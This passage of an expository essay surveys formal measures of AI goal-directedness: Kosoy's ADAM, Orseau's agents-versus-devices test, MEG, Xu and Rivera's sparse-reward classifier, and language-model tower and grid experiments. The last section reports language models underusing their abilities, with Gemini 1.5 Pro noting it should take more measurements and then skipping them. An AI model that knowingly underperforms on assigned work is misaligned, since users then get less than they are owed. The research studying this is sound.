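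A natural programming language would settle the remaining choices. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's unsuccessful 2010 attempt to find one. He imagined universal computers simulating one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and looked for a distribution over computers that would stay the same as the process continued, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only languages that have short translations to and from some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language. The condition may also exclude too few languages. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a language rigged so that departures from a policy are penalized can run programs from the reference language with about 7 extra bits, if the agent is to follow the policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.01. Translation the other way is also short if the policy is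 simple.

A symmetric prior gives each environment the same weight as a copy with the rewards reversed. Under such a prior, an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half in Legg and Hutter's measure, because it does as badly in one environment of each pair as it does well in the other. This fixes the score for random behavior but doesn't determine which of two other policies is better.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes a more practical approach, comparing what happened with what would have happened by default, for instance if the agent had not acted. In an example from the comments, a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a cleaning robot, so when the robot tidies it, that counts as 11 bits of optimisation. One could estimate such probabilities by experiment, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot. Another commenter thinks that finding the right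 default distribution is "the entire problem", since it already contains the answer to how hard each task is.

Removing the agent is usually the wrong way to infer its goals. If nobody walks through the 20 rooms, nobody eats, so an agent that finds a single meal by accident has done something that would never have happened without it. To learn whether the agent was aiming for the food, we have to compare it with something else that walks through the rooms, so we still have to choose what that should be.

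## Kosoy's agency measures and the price of computation

To use the random-policy score g(π|U), an observer must choose a baseline and an environment. Vanessa Kosoy's agency measures instead compare a policy with the shortest program that does as well, and they let the observer ascribe any beliefs to the agent, with a penalty in bits. The comparison with the shortest program creates a new problem, because a very short program can be a very good optimizer.

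### Charging for beliefs

Kosoy gave her first definition in a forum post about whether behavior alone can show that an agent has goals, and which goals it has. Suppose an observer ascribes a utility function U and beliefs ζ to an agent with policy π. Let C be a measure of complexity, which for now can simply be description length, and let ζ₀ be a simplicity prior over environments. Then π has "goal-directed intelligence" of at least g bits if, for some U and ζ, every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on U under ζ satisfies

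$$C(\pi') \;\ge\; D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g.$$

In other words, the combined complexity of the goal and the beliefs must be at least g bits lower than that of any policy that matches π. Kosoy notes that for a fixed U and ζ, this measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies in place of outcomes and each policy weighted by 2^−C.

The term $D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \| \zeta)$, called relative entropy, is the price of the beliefs. Draw a hypothesis about the environment from ζ₀, divide its weight under ζ₀ by its weight under ζ, and take the base-2 logarithm. The average of this number over all draws is the price. If ζ gives every hypothesis at least an eighth of its weight under ζ₀, the price is at most 3 bits. If ζ rules out something that ζ₀ allows, the price is infinite. (When there are several ways to write the same beliefs as a mixture of hypotheses, Kosoy uses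 the cheapest.)

A measure of agency has to penalize complex beliefs because a dogmatic prior can make any policy π optimal, even for a simple and sensible goal. Kosoy argued that her definition prevents this, since encoding the policy in the goal or the beliefs would make them as complex as the policy itself, leaving no difference in complexity.

That is right for goals, but the formula as written has a loophole for beliefs. It penalizes the weight that an agent takes away from other hypotheses, but not the complexity of the hypothesis that receives it. For example, a dogmatic prior can put odds of 100 to 1 on punishment for departing from π and let the remaining 1/101 of the weight follow ζ₀. The penalty is at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits, however complicated π is. If coin tosses determined all of π's actions, and rewards lose 1 percent of their value with each step of delay, a policy that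 does as well as π under these beliefs has to copy roughly π's first 450 actions, which takes roughly 450 bits. With a 30-bit goal, the formula then assigns the coin tosses more than 400 bits of intelligence.

### The Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure

Kosoy's later measure, ADAM, prices beliefs in a way that closes this loophole. It appears in *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, her overview of a research program that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Every universal computer M has its own simplicity prior over environments, $\zeta_M$, which favors environments with short programs on M. To ascribe beliefs to an agent, the observer names a computer. A fixed reference computer M₀ measures all description lengths, including that of M. Kosoy defines

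$$\mathrm{ADAM}(\pi) = \sup_{U,\,M} \Big( \min_{\pi' \succeq \pi} K(\pi') - K(U, M) \Big),$$

where π′ ⪰ π means that π′ does at least as well as π on U under the beliefs $\zeta_M$. To calculate ADAM, pick a goal and a computer, and find the shortest policy that does as well as π. Subtract the length of the shortest program that outputs both the goal and the computer. The supremum is the largest surplus that any choice of U and M can achieve, or the limit that the surpluses approach.

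If a computer's simplicity prior assigns high probability to punishment for departing from π, the computer must have the relevant part of π built into it. Describing that computer takes about as many bits as the dogmatic belief saves, so there is no net saving.

ADAM measures how many more bits an equally successful policy needs than the goal and beliefs do, so a longer utility function lowers this surplus. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead loosely summarizes ADAM as the complexity of the simplest utility function that describes π well.

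Counting the bits needed to describe an agent's beliefs can greatly change its score. Suppose an agent has memorized 1,000 hidden food positions, so its policy takes about 1,000 bits to describe. If the observer takes the real building as given, the goal "find food" takes 8 bits, and the net score is about 992. Under ADAM, the observer must also ascribe to the agent the belief that the food is in those 1,000 places. That takes about 1,000 more bits, so the net score falls to about −8.

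Kosoy conjectures that no other ascription does much better on average for such policies. If a program turns coin tosses into policies, she conjectures that their average ADAM is at most about the length of the program. Coin tosses easily produce policies with long descriptions, but she expects most of those policies not to be agents.

ADAM covers only utility functions that a program can calculate to any desired accuracy, with values between 0 and 1. This rules out some goals that are easy to state. Suppose an agent gets 1 if a certain light never comes on and 0 if it ever does. No program can calculate this utility function, because it would have to confirm from a finite record that the light will stay off forever. A commenter offered a similar function as an example of one that is computable but discontinuous, and Kosoy pointed out that it isn't computable. Discounting avoids the problem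 because events far enough in the future barely affect the total.

### What ADAM guarantees

ADAM can't exceed K(π) by more than a constant, because π always matches itself. Kosoy therefore interprets ADAM as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. ADAM also can't fall far below zero, because an observer can always ascribe a constant utility function, which takes a few bits to describe and which every policy satisfies.

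AIXI has an infinite ADAM because no computable policy does as well. Kosoy notes elsewhere that AIXI becomes computable, or even stupid, on some specially chosen computers, and the ADAM of those versions cannot exceed K(π). Some computable policies have arbitrarily high scores, with nearly every bit of their description contributing to agency.

Changing the reference computer changes ADAM by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter's measure from *Universal Intelligence* (2007) has no such guarantee, because some reference computers produce a dogmatic prior under which an agent that only repeats a single action gets the highest score. *Universal Intelligence* also applies Occam's razor only to hypotheses about the environment, and explicitly not to good solutions, whereas ADAM depends directly on the length of the shortest description of a good solution.

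Kosoy also defines two variants that use random policies. Let ξ be the universal baseline, and let ψ be a simplicity prior over pairs of a utility function and a computer. Then

$$\mathrm{ADAM}'(\pi) = \sup_{U,\,M} \Big( -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}[\pi' \succeq \pi] - K(U, M) \Big),$$

$$\mathrm{ADAM}''(\pi) = \log_2 \, \mathbb{E}_{(U,M) \sim \psi} \left[ \frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}[\pi' \succeq \pi]} \right].$$

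ADAM′ is the highest net score a policy can get under the universal baseline when the score includes a penalty for beliefs as well as goals. ADAM″ averages over all goals and beliefs instead of picking the best pair.

Up to a constant, ADAM′ is never larger than either of the others. If the shortest policy that does as well as π has n bits, a random program will be that policy with probability about 2^−n, so the logarithm in ADAM′ can't be much more than n. ADAM″ can't be much smaller than ADAM′ because its average includes the best pair, with a weight of about 2^−K(U,M). Kosoy asks whether all three are equal up to a constant. ADAM and ADAM′ could differ if no short program did as well as π but very many long ones did. She slightly prefers ADAM because she hasn't shown for the variants that nearly all of a policy's bits can contribute to its agency.

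### The contrived goal and the wrapper

The contrived utility function $U_\pi$ gets a surplus of about zero because a program barely longer than $U_\pi$ itself does as well as π. This is also why $U_\pi$ can't get a large net score under the universal baseline.

A commenter on Kosoy's first definition objected that every policy π optimizes some reward function that takes only a few more bits to describe than π does. A short wrapper around π is enough to define a reward for doing what π does. Kosoy replied that a goal explains a policy only if its description is much shorter than the policy's, so the difference in bits should be "substantially negative."

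The commenter then pointed out that anything the wrapper does to shorten the description of the reward function also shortens that of the policy, and asked how a policy could ever be much more complex than its reward function. Kosoy answered that a policy can never be much more complex than a contrived reward function for it, and that this is why her measure rejects such functions in favor of others.

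This answers the objection about contrived goals. But a version of the commenter's inequality holds for every goal, as long as the environment is computable and computation carries no penalty.

### Short programs that optimize well

A program that states the goal and a computable environment ζ can search for the best policy π\*, as the random programs could in the 20 rooms, so

$$K(\pi^*) \le K(U) + K(\zeta) + c.$$

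Describing the best policy never takes many more bits than describing the goal and the environment together, even if the policy plays perfect chess. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) makes the same point about sequences of actions. Given the environment, describing the best sequence of t actions takes only about as many bits as stating the number t. Working out those actions may still be very hard. The paper gives the example of chess, where knowing the rules and the opponent's moves doesn't make it trivial to win as quickly as possible.

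A patternless record of actions isn't evidence of a complex policy either, as the agent that walks to visible food showed. The paper's example is an agent that copies each digit of a patternless sequence.

Kosoy at first concluded from this inequality that description length alone could never work. She later noticed that the inequality doesn't apply to the simplicity prior. Each environment in the prior is computable, but the prior as a whole isn't, because calculating it would require knowing which programs ever produce an output. So no search routine can find the best policy under $\zeta_M$, and a policy can be much longer than its goal and beliefs.

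A machine with n internal states takes at most about n log n bits to describe, and Kosoy asked in an exchange with another commenter whether some such machines have an ADAM close to that limit. The commenter proposed a rival program that tries every machine up to a certain size and imitates the best one. Since a few bits are enough to specify an enormous size, the rival would be very short, and no machine of ordinary size could have a high ADAM. Kosoy replied that the rival can't determine which machine is best, because measuring performance requires the simplicity prior. A program can approximate that prior if it contains some bits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, but those bits have no pattern, so including them makes the program longer.

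Someone else then argued that a good optimizer can have a short description without such bits. AIXI has computable approximations that consider more programs, and run them for longer, as n increases. An approximation that pursues the goal Û has a description of length C₀ + K(Û) + K(n), where C₀ is the length of the general algorithm. K(n) can be small even when n is enormous. For example, the Ackermann function A(k,k) grows so fast that A(4,4) is about as large as a tower of seven 2s, each the exponent of the one below. Setting n = A(k,k) adds only about log₂ k bits to the description.

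Suppose the algorithm takes 200 bits, the goal takes 5,000, and k is 1,000, so the whole agent takes about 5,210 bits. Let Ū be the goal that gives this agent its highest surplus. For simplicity, assume the agent's beliefs are those of the reference computer.

- If Ū takes at least 4,800 bits, the surplus is at most 5,210 − 4,800 = 410, because the agent always matches itself.
- If Ū takes fewer than 4,800 bits, consider the same algorithm with Ū as its goal. It takes 210 bits plus the length of Ū. If it does at least as well on Ū as the agent does, the surplus is at most 210.

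So the score is at most about 410 bits, or 2C₀ + log₂ k in general. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the agent's real goal. Raising k from a thousand to a million makes the search far larger but raises the limit by only about 10 bits.

The commenter didn't claim a proof. The second case assumes that an algorithm designed to pursue Ū does at least as well on Ū as one designed to pursue something else, which seems reasonable but may have exceptions. The approximation also misses programs that run for more than A(k,k) steps before they halt. The commenter thought it would be odd if ADAM worked only because of such programs. But a surplus well above this limit would need a source, and the bits of Chaitin's constant supply facts about which programs eventually halt, which have little to do with an agent's ability to play chess or build a bridge.

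Kosoy called this an important point and said she was well aware of it. She expects ADAM in this form to be only a toy model and thinks a realistic version needs a measure of complexity that also counts computation.

### Putting a price on computation

Kosoy had already defined such a measure in the post that contains her first definition. A program P runs once and outputs a circuit R, which then chooses the agent's actions one step at a time while keeping track of an internal state. She compares R to a recurrent neural network. Running P then corresponds to training the network, and running R to using it. The measure counts five resources:

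| Resource | How to measure it | How it enters the total |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Length of P | Directly, at a price of 1 |
| Computation time | Size of R | As a logarithm |
| Computation space | Depth of R, or the logarithm of the number of internal states if that is larger | Directly |
| Precomputation time | Time P takes to run | As a logarithm |
| Precomputation space | Memory P needs | Directly |

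The complexity C is the sum of these five numbers, each multiplied by a coefficient. Some coefficients can be zero. The same measure applies to utility functions and to environments with finitely many states. Giving each environment a weight of 2^−C produces a simplicity prior that also favors environments that take few resources to compute.

Kosoy uses the logarithm of time so that searching for an answer adds about as many bits to the total as storing it. Suppose a safe opens only for one 60-bit code. A short formula checks codes quickly, but the only way to find the right code is to try them all. Stating the goal of opening the safe, including the formula, takes 30 bits, and a search routine takes 6. A policy can either store the code, which takes about 60 bits, or search through 2⁶⁰ codes. If precomputation time is the only computational resource counted, the totals are as follows.

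| Price of each doubling of search time | Policy that searches | Policy that stores the code | Surplus over the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 60 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 60 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 96 | 60 | 30 |

When the price of computation is zero, the agent gets only 6 bits for opening the safe, the length of the search routine. At a price of 0.5 or more, storing the code is the least complex way to succeed once computation is counted, and the surplus is 30 bits. The agent gets credit because checking a code takes far less computation than finding it. The contrived goal gains nothing from this, because checking whether an agent acts as π would act requires running π, so the goal is about as complex as the policy at any price.

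A commenter's 2C₀ + log₂ k limit also disappears, since an algorithm that runs for A(k,k) steps now counts as more complex than any policy that anyone could write down. But Kosoy leaves it to the observer to choose how heavily to penalize computation, and in the table the same agent can score anywhere from 6 to 30 bits depending on that choice. She does argue that raising the penalty can lower an agent's score by at most a constant, so an agent that is very smart under a low penalty remains very smart under a high one.

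She also suggests measuring an agent's intelligence by the lowest price of computation at which no finite machine can match the agent at a bounded cost, if such a price exists. The prior has the same mathematical form as the distribution of energies in a gas, with prices in place of thermodynamic parameters, and she wonders whether this lowest price marks something like a phase transition. For a more realistic ADAM, she would prefer a "frugal" universal prior, a version of the simplicity prior designed for agents with limited computing power. Constructing one is still an open problem.

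### Is the inferred goal unique?

A high score shows that some goal explains the policy well. To infer what an agent wants, we also need to know that very different goals don't explain it equally well. Kosoy studies this question in a simpler case, in which the observer knows the agent's beliefs ζ:

$$\mathrm{ADAM}_0(\pi) = \sup_{U} \Big( \min_{\pi' \succeq \pi} K(\pi') - K(U) \Big).$$

The candidates for the agent's goal are the utility functions with the highest or near-highest surplus. If the beliefs stay the same, changing the reference computer changes each surplus by at most a constant. That can still change which goal ranks first when the surpluses are small, so Kosoy expects stable answers only for policies with very high scores.

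Kosoy therefore started with the extreme case, a policy that has an infinite score and is exactly AIXI for some computable utility function. She conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, those functions are "locally equivalent." This means that every infinite history has a beginning such that, across all histories that share it, one function equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiplier and the constant can differ for different beginnings.

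The commenter Frank_R raised two doubts in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*. One was whether the two functions have to be related by a multiplier and a constant, since squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1 leaves its best outcomes unchanged. Kosoy replied that squaring changes expected values. An agent prefers a certain utility of 0.5 to an even chance of 0.8 or 0, which has an expected utility of 0.4. After squaring, the certain option is worth 0.25 and the gamble 0.32, so the preference reverses.

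Frank_R's other doubt refuted the conjecture. If a Go position that good players never reach is worth −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy stays the same. Kosoy agreed and gave a simple counterexample, in which the optimal policy for a utility function U₁ never takes a certain action. A second function, U₂, equals U₁ except after that action, where U₂ is always 0. This change only makes the action less attractive, so the same policy is optimal for both functions, but the functions usually aren't locally equivalent after that action.

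Kosoy listed four possible repairs:

- allow only utility functions that depend on observations and not on actions;
- use "instrumental" reward functions, a special class from her earlier work;
- compare the two functions only on histories that the policy can bring about;
- require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

Comparing only histories that the policy can bring about may not be enough for the alignment protocol Kosoy wants to build on ADAM, in which an AI pursues a person's goals better than the person can. It's also unclear how the requirement that a policy be optimal even after actions it doesn't take would extend to agents with finite scores.

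Another commenter objected to the repair that allows only observations. Suppose an agent sees a green or a red light at each step, and let k be the number of green lights before the first red one. Define U₁ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and U₂ = 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, which both increase with k. Suppose also that the agent assigns a probability of at least ¾ to the hypothesis that pressing a green button always produces a green light and pressing a red button always produces a red one. After n green lights, pressing green has an expected U₁ of at least 1 − 0.625 × 2⁻ⁿ, and pressing red at most 1 − 0.75 × 2⁻ⁿ. For U₂, the bounds are at least 1 − 0.5 × 3⁻ⁿ for green and at most 1 − 0.75 × 3⁻ⁿ for red. "Always press green" is therefore optimal for both functions. But no single multiplier can convert U₂ into U₁, because near the history in which every light is green, it would have to equal 1.5ⁿ for every large n at once.

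The commenter acknowledged that this example has a limitation. "Always press green" is a very simple policy, so its score is about zero, while the conjecture is meant for policies with infinite scores. The commenter suspected that the problem would remain for those policies but found it hard to construct an example.

An AI that wants to help someone may not need to identify their utility function uniquely. In her earlier post, Kosoy conjectured that if two accounts of an agent's goal and beliefs both give it a high enough score, acting optimally on one account is nearly optimal on the other. She considered this especially important because it contradicts Armstrong's view that nobody can deduce preferences from behavior alone. A critic objected that two utility functions could still share the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behavior that serves the unknown goal,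 so a mistake about the goal is harmless if it doesn't affect behavior. She hoped for results in which an observer watches an agent that does as well as its limited computing power allows, then pursues the same goal with more computing power. But she said she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, and that another version might work.

### Research since ADAM

Kosoy's more recent work has not focused on ADAM. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request for her research group, lists three main areas: how learners can exploit the way the world is built from simpler parts, how agents can reason about their own computations, and how several agents can learn about one another. The papers she has announced deal with learners that may give several answers at once and with decisions under uncertain models. Some of this work may help account for the computation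 agents use, since it concerns agents with limited resources, but it doesn't directly address ADAM's open conjectures.

Some researchers doubt that any such measure can be objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations. ADAM does measure a kind of fit, and the observer must decide what counts as an action and an observation, and how heavily to penalize computation. Once the observer has made those choices, though, the number of bits a goal saves is a fact about the policy, and observers who use different reference computers will agree on it up to a constant.

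There is no precise definition of goals yet, but Levine points to a measure that doesn't need one, an AI system's time horizon. This is the highest task difficulty at which the system succeeds about half the time. It measures how capable an agent is, but not what its goals are.

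## Experiments that measure goal-directedness

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that ranks goals by the net score, g(π|U) − K(U). *Finding Goals in the World Model* mentions a toy implementation, but Gillen, Larsen and Crook do not seem to have released any results from it. Other researchers have computed related quantities, at first in small grid worlds and more recently with language models. Each of their methods needs some way to exclude contrived goals, and usually the researchers do this by choosing which goals the method may consider.

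### Agents and devices

Something that moves around a grid may be pursuing a goal, or it may only be reacting to whatever is in front of it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes' rule to compare these explanations. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" is a goal plus a tendency to take the best action for it. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all devices, and $M_g$ the same average over all goals. If both explanations start out equally likely,

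$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

In the experiment, a triangle moves among walls and four colored balloons. A device responds to the kind of cell it faces and its own last action, which makes 24 possible contexts. With four possible actions in each context, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The model also allows for noise. There are only four goals, one for each balloon. An agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε.

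The table lists each explanation's score in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The explanation with the lower score is better.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, over 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
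| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the route is hard to find and no simple reactive rule would produce it. Both explanations are poor for the random walk. Treating the four actions as equally likely at each step encodes 100 steps of the walk in 138.6 nats, fewer than with either explanation, but the method can only return one of those two.

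In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns toward a different one. If the agent's goal is fixed, the agent explanation takes 92.1 nats and the device explanation takes 64.5, so the device explanation is favored. If the model lets agents change goals occasionally, the agent explanation takes only 30.3 nats and is clearly favored. Which explanation is favored can therefore depend on how much freedom the observer gives each one.

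The experiment gave all four goals equal weight, so it did not test a simplicity prior. It excluded contrived goals only by leaving them off the list. Suppose that for every deterministic device we add a goal that rewards whatever the device would do, and we weight all these goals equally. If running in circles involves just four contexts, one goal in 4⁴ = 256 fits the behavior perfectly, which gives the agent explanation a penalty of 5.5 nats. Averaging over ε adds another 3.3 nats for a flawless run of 25 steps. The total penalty is then at most 8.8 nats, and the odds favor classifying the circling triangle as an agent by about 10,000 to 1.

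The wall-following run has a similar problem. The triangle turns whenever it meets a wall, and the method classifies it as a device with near certainty. But the method compared the device explanation only with goals involving balloons. It didn't test the goal of avoiding walls, though Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to attribute that goal to the triangle.

For the general case, they propose a simplicity prior over both devices and goals. They recognize that this creates a near-tie, as with two-part codes, because a device can contain an agent's goal and planner and so is never much longer than the agent. They therefore suggest penalizing devices for computation time. Since agents would not be penalized for their planning, everything might then look like an agent, so they also suggest a penalty of two bits for each bit of a goal's description. This amounts to an exchange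 rate of one half between success and complexity. They did not test any of these proposals in the grid world.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott et al. measure how much better an observer can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

A goal doesn't predict anything until we say how competently the agent pursues it. For each level of expected utility, MacDermott et al. therefore take the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where Q measures the action's value and β is the agent's rationality. (This β is not the exchange rate.) The score uses the β that predicts best:

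$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the predicted probability of the action taken at step t, and |A| is the number of available actions. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and one side has cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. One that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 nats.

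A constant goal scores zero because every policy achieves the same utility under it. The most random of these policies is uniform guessing, which is the baseline the score subtracts. Multiplying a goal by a nonzero number or adding a constant doesn't change its score.

Because β can be negative, a policy gets the same score for U as for the negated goal, −U. A policy that does as badly as possible on U therefore scores as high as one that does as well as possible. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott et al. consider this reasonable, because consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident either. They note that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than random. That would bring back the assumption built into g, that agents tend to do better than chance at what they want.

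Contrived goals are a serious problem for MEG if the allowed goals are unrestricted. MacDermott et al. point out that every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, because some utility function over its own actions makes it the only optimal policy. In the example of the 20 rooms, the careless agent finds the food 17 times. The best prediction under "find food" gives the agent an 85 percent chance of finding the food in each room, so that goal scores 7.8 bits, while the contrived goal scores 20 bits.

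To avoid this, they restrict what a utility function can depend on, allowing functions of the state of the world, for example, but not of the agent's own actions. So they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative, but don't use one. With the description lengths assumed earlier for the 20 rooms, such a penalty would only just work, with "find food" scoring a net −0.2 bits, the constant goal −2 and the contrived goal −5.

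Restricting utility functions to states rules out less than it seems to, because states often record actions. If the state includes which side of the room the agent is standing on, a utility function over states can reward the agent's exact route.

An experiment in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid, shows a mild version of this. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top row while wind sometimes blows it upward. MacDermott et al. enlarged the goal region from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for each size. They scored each policy on its true goal, then used a small neural network to search for the utility function over states that gave the highest score.

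| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true goal (nats) | Highest MEG found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

In the first row, the search found no goal that scored as high as the true goal, which is possible because the method guarantees only a lower bound. In the other rows, the true goal scores far lower than the goal the search found. MacDermott et al. explain that the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better.

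A simplicity penalty would probably not be enough to put the true goal ahead. With four squares, the true goal trails by 16.5 nats, or about 24 bits, but specifying which of the four squares count takes only about 4 bits.

Random mistakes also lower the score sharply. A policy that acted at random 10 percent of the time scored 2.4 nats for the environment's own reward, though it scored 26.1 for a utility function found by the search. A likely reason is that mistakes in MEG's model are rarer when they lose more reward, while these random mistakes were as common next to the cliff as anywhere else.

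MEG also can't distinguish means from ends. MacDermott et al. prove that if an agent's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the outcome. Since the score covers only the situations a policy reaches, two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores.

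### Sparse rewards as simple goals

Of all these methods, the one in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* comes closest to combining simplicity with a comparison to random policies. Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity: a reward function is sparse if it gives rewards for only a few states or transitions between states. They then ask how much likelier a policy is to come from optimizing a random sparse reward function than from choosing every action at random:

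$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{sparse rewards})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random actions})} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Counting all the reward functions that favor a policy is impractical, so Xu and Rivera generate the same number of policies each way and train a classifier to tell them apart. They call the classifier's estimated probability that a policy came from sparse rewards p.

This method neutralizes contrived goals by averaging over reward functions instead of looking for the best one. Every policy has its own contrived reward function, and the sampling procedure is equally likely to produce any of them, so they don't favor one policy over another. The constant goal has no effect either, because it makes all policies equally good. The drawback is that G indicates whether a policy looks goal-directed but not what its goal is.

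Sparsity is a rough substitute for a short description. Rewards at a hundred arbitrary squares of a large grid are sparse but need a long list, whereas a dense reward for every step spent on the left half can be stated in a few words. The reward functions in the first experiment also weren't very sparse. The environments had 10 states and 4 actions, so 40 transitions, and the number of rewarded transitions was a random number from 1 to 40. A contrived reward function needs to reward only 10 transitions, one for each state, so it is sparser than most of the functions sampled.

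Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 such environments, in which the agent could choose to stay put in any state. Simple classifiers could partly separate optimized policies from random ones. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put. Optimized policies did so less often and tended to visit states from which they could reach many others. But the classifiers failed to distinguish policies optimized for sparse rewards from those optimized for dense ones, the comparison that isolated simplicity. In environments with less structure, even optimized policies were hard to tell from random ones.

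The next environment was Taxi, a standard game with 500 states in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera gave rewards in only 1 percent of states, and their classifiers learned to tell sparse from dense, but the classifiers probably did not learn to detect goals. When Xu and Rivera took policies trained to play Taxi and changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings barely changed. When they changed actions that kept the taxi in place, the ratings went up. The classifiers seem to have measured how often a policy keeps the taxi in place. Xu and Rivera call the generalization tests inconclusive.

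They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on math problems, computing the training loss from either every token or one random token per text. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations could tell the two kinds of training apart on a second set of math problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per text in between. Predicting one token of a math solution is not a simpler goal than predicting all of them, so the experiment detects a difference in training but has little bearing on simplicity priors.

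### Language models with a stated goal

Work on language models since then has mostly avoided contrived goals by stating the goal in the prompt. The question is how well the model pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't try very hard. They define

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

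where R is the total reward, "random" means choosing actions uniformly at random, and "capable" means making full use of the abilities the model has. If the careless agent could find the food in all 20 rooms, its score is (17 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.7. If 17 rooms is the best it can do, the score is 1. A constant goal gives 0/0, so the score is undefined.

The tasks involve building towers from three to five blocks. In one, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with an error of about 10 percent. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model measured a single block when that was its whole task. They then simulated how good its towers would be if it measured every block that carefully.

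Most of the eight models fell short of a full score, usually because they took too few measurements. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. In one test, telling the model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to reach a full score.

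The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. But it only measures directedness toward the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model with that goal would have a reason to skip measurements. Testing for that goal would require comparing several possible goals, which this method doesn't do. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

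Low scores can also come from false beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to read a model's beliefs from its internal activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid visible in the prompt. Its moves got worse on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as expected if the model was responding to the task and not to the grid's orientation.

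In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. An observer who saw only these runs might conclude that the model wants keys. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games.

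To recover the model's picture of the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The predictions were right about 70 percent of the time or slightly more. The decoded grids usually had the agent and the goal in roughly the right area but were vague about walls. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

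That figure needs a baseline, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid, so many wrong moves would be optimal even on a badly wrong map. In the mazes, where usually only one move is optimal, the figure was 37 percent, and a map that recommended a random move would agree with the model 25 percent of the time. Overall, the model's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded one.

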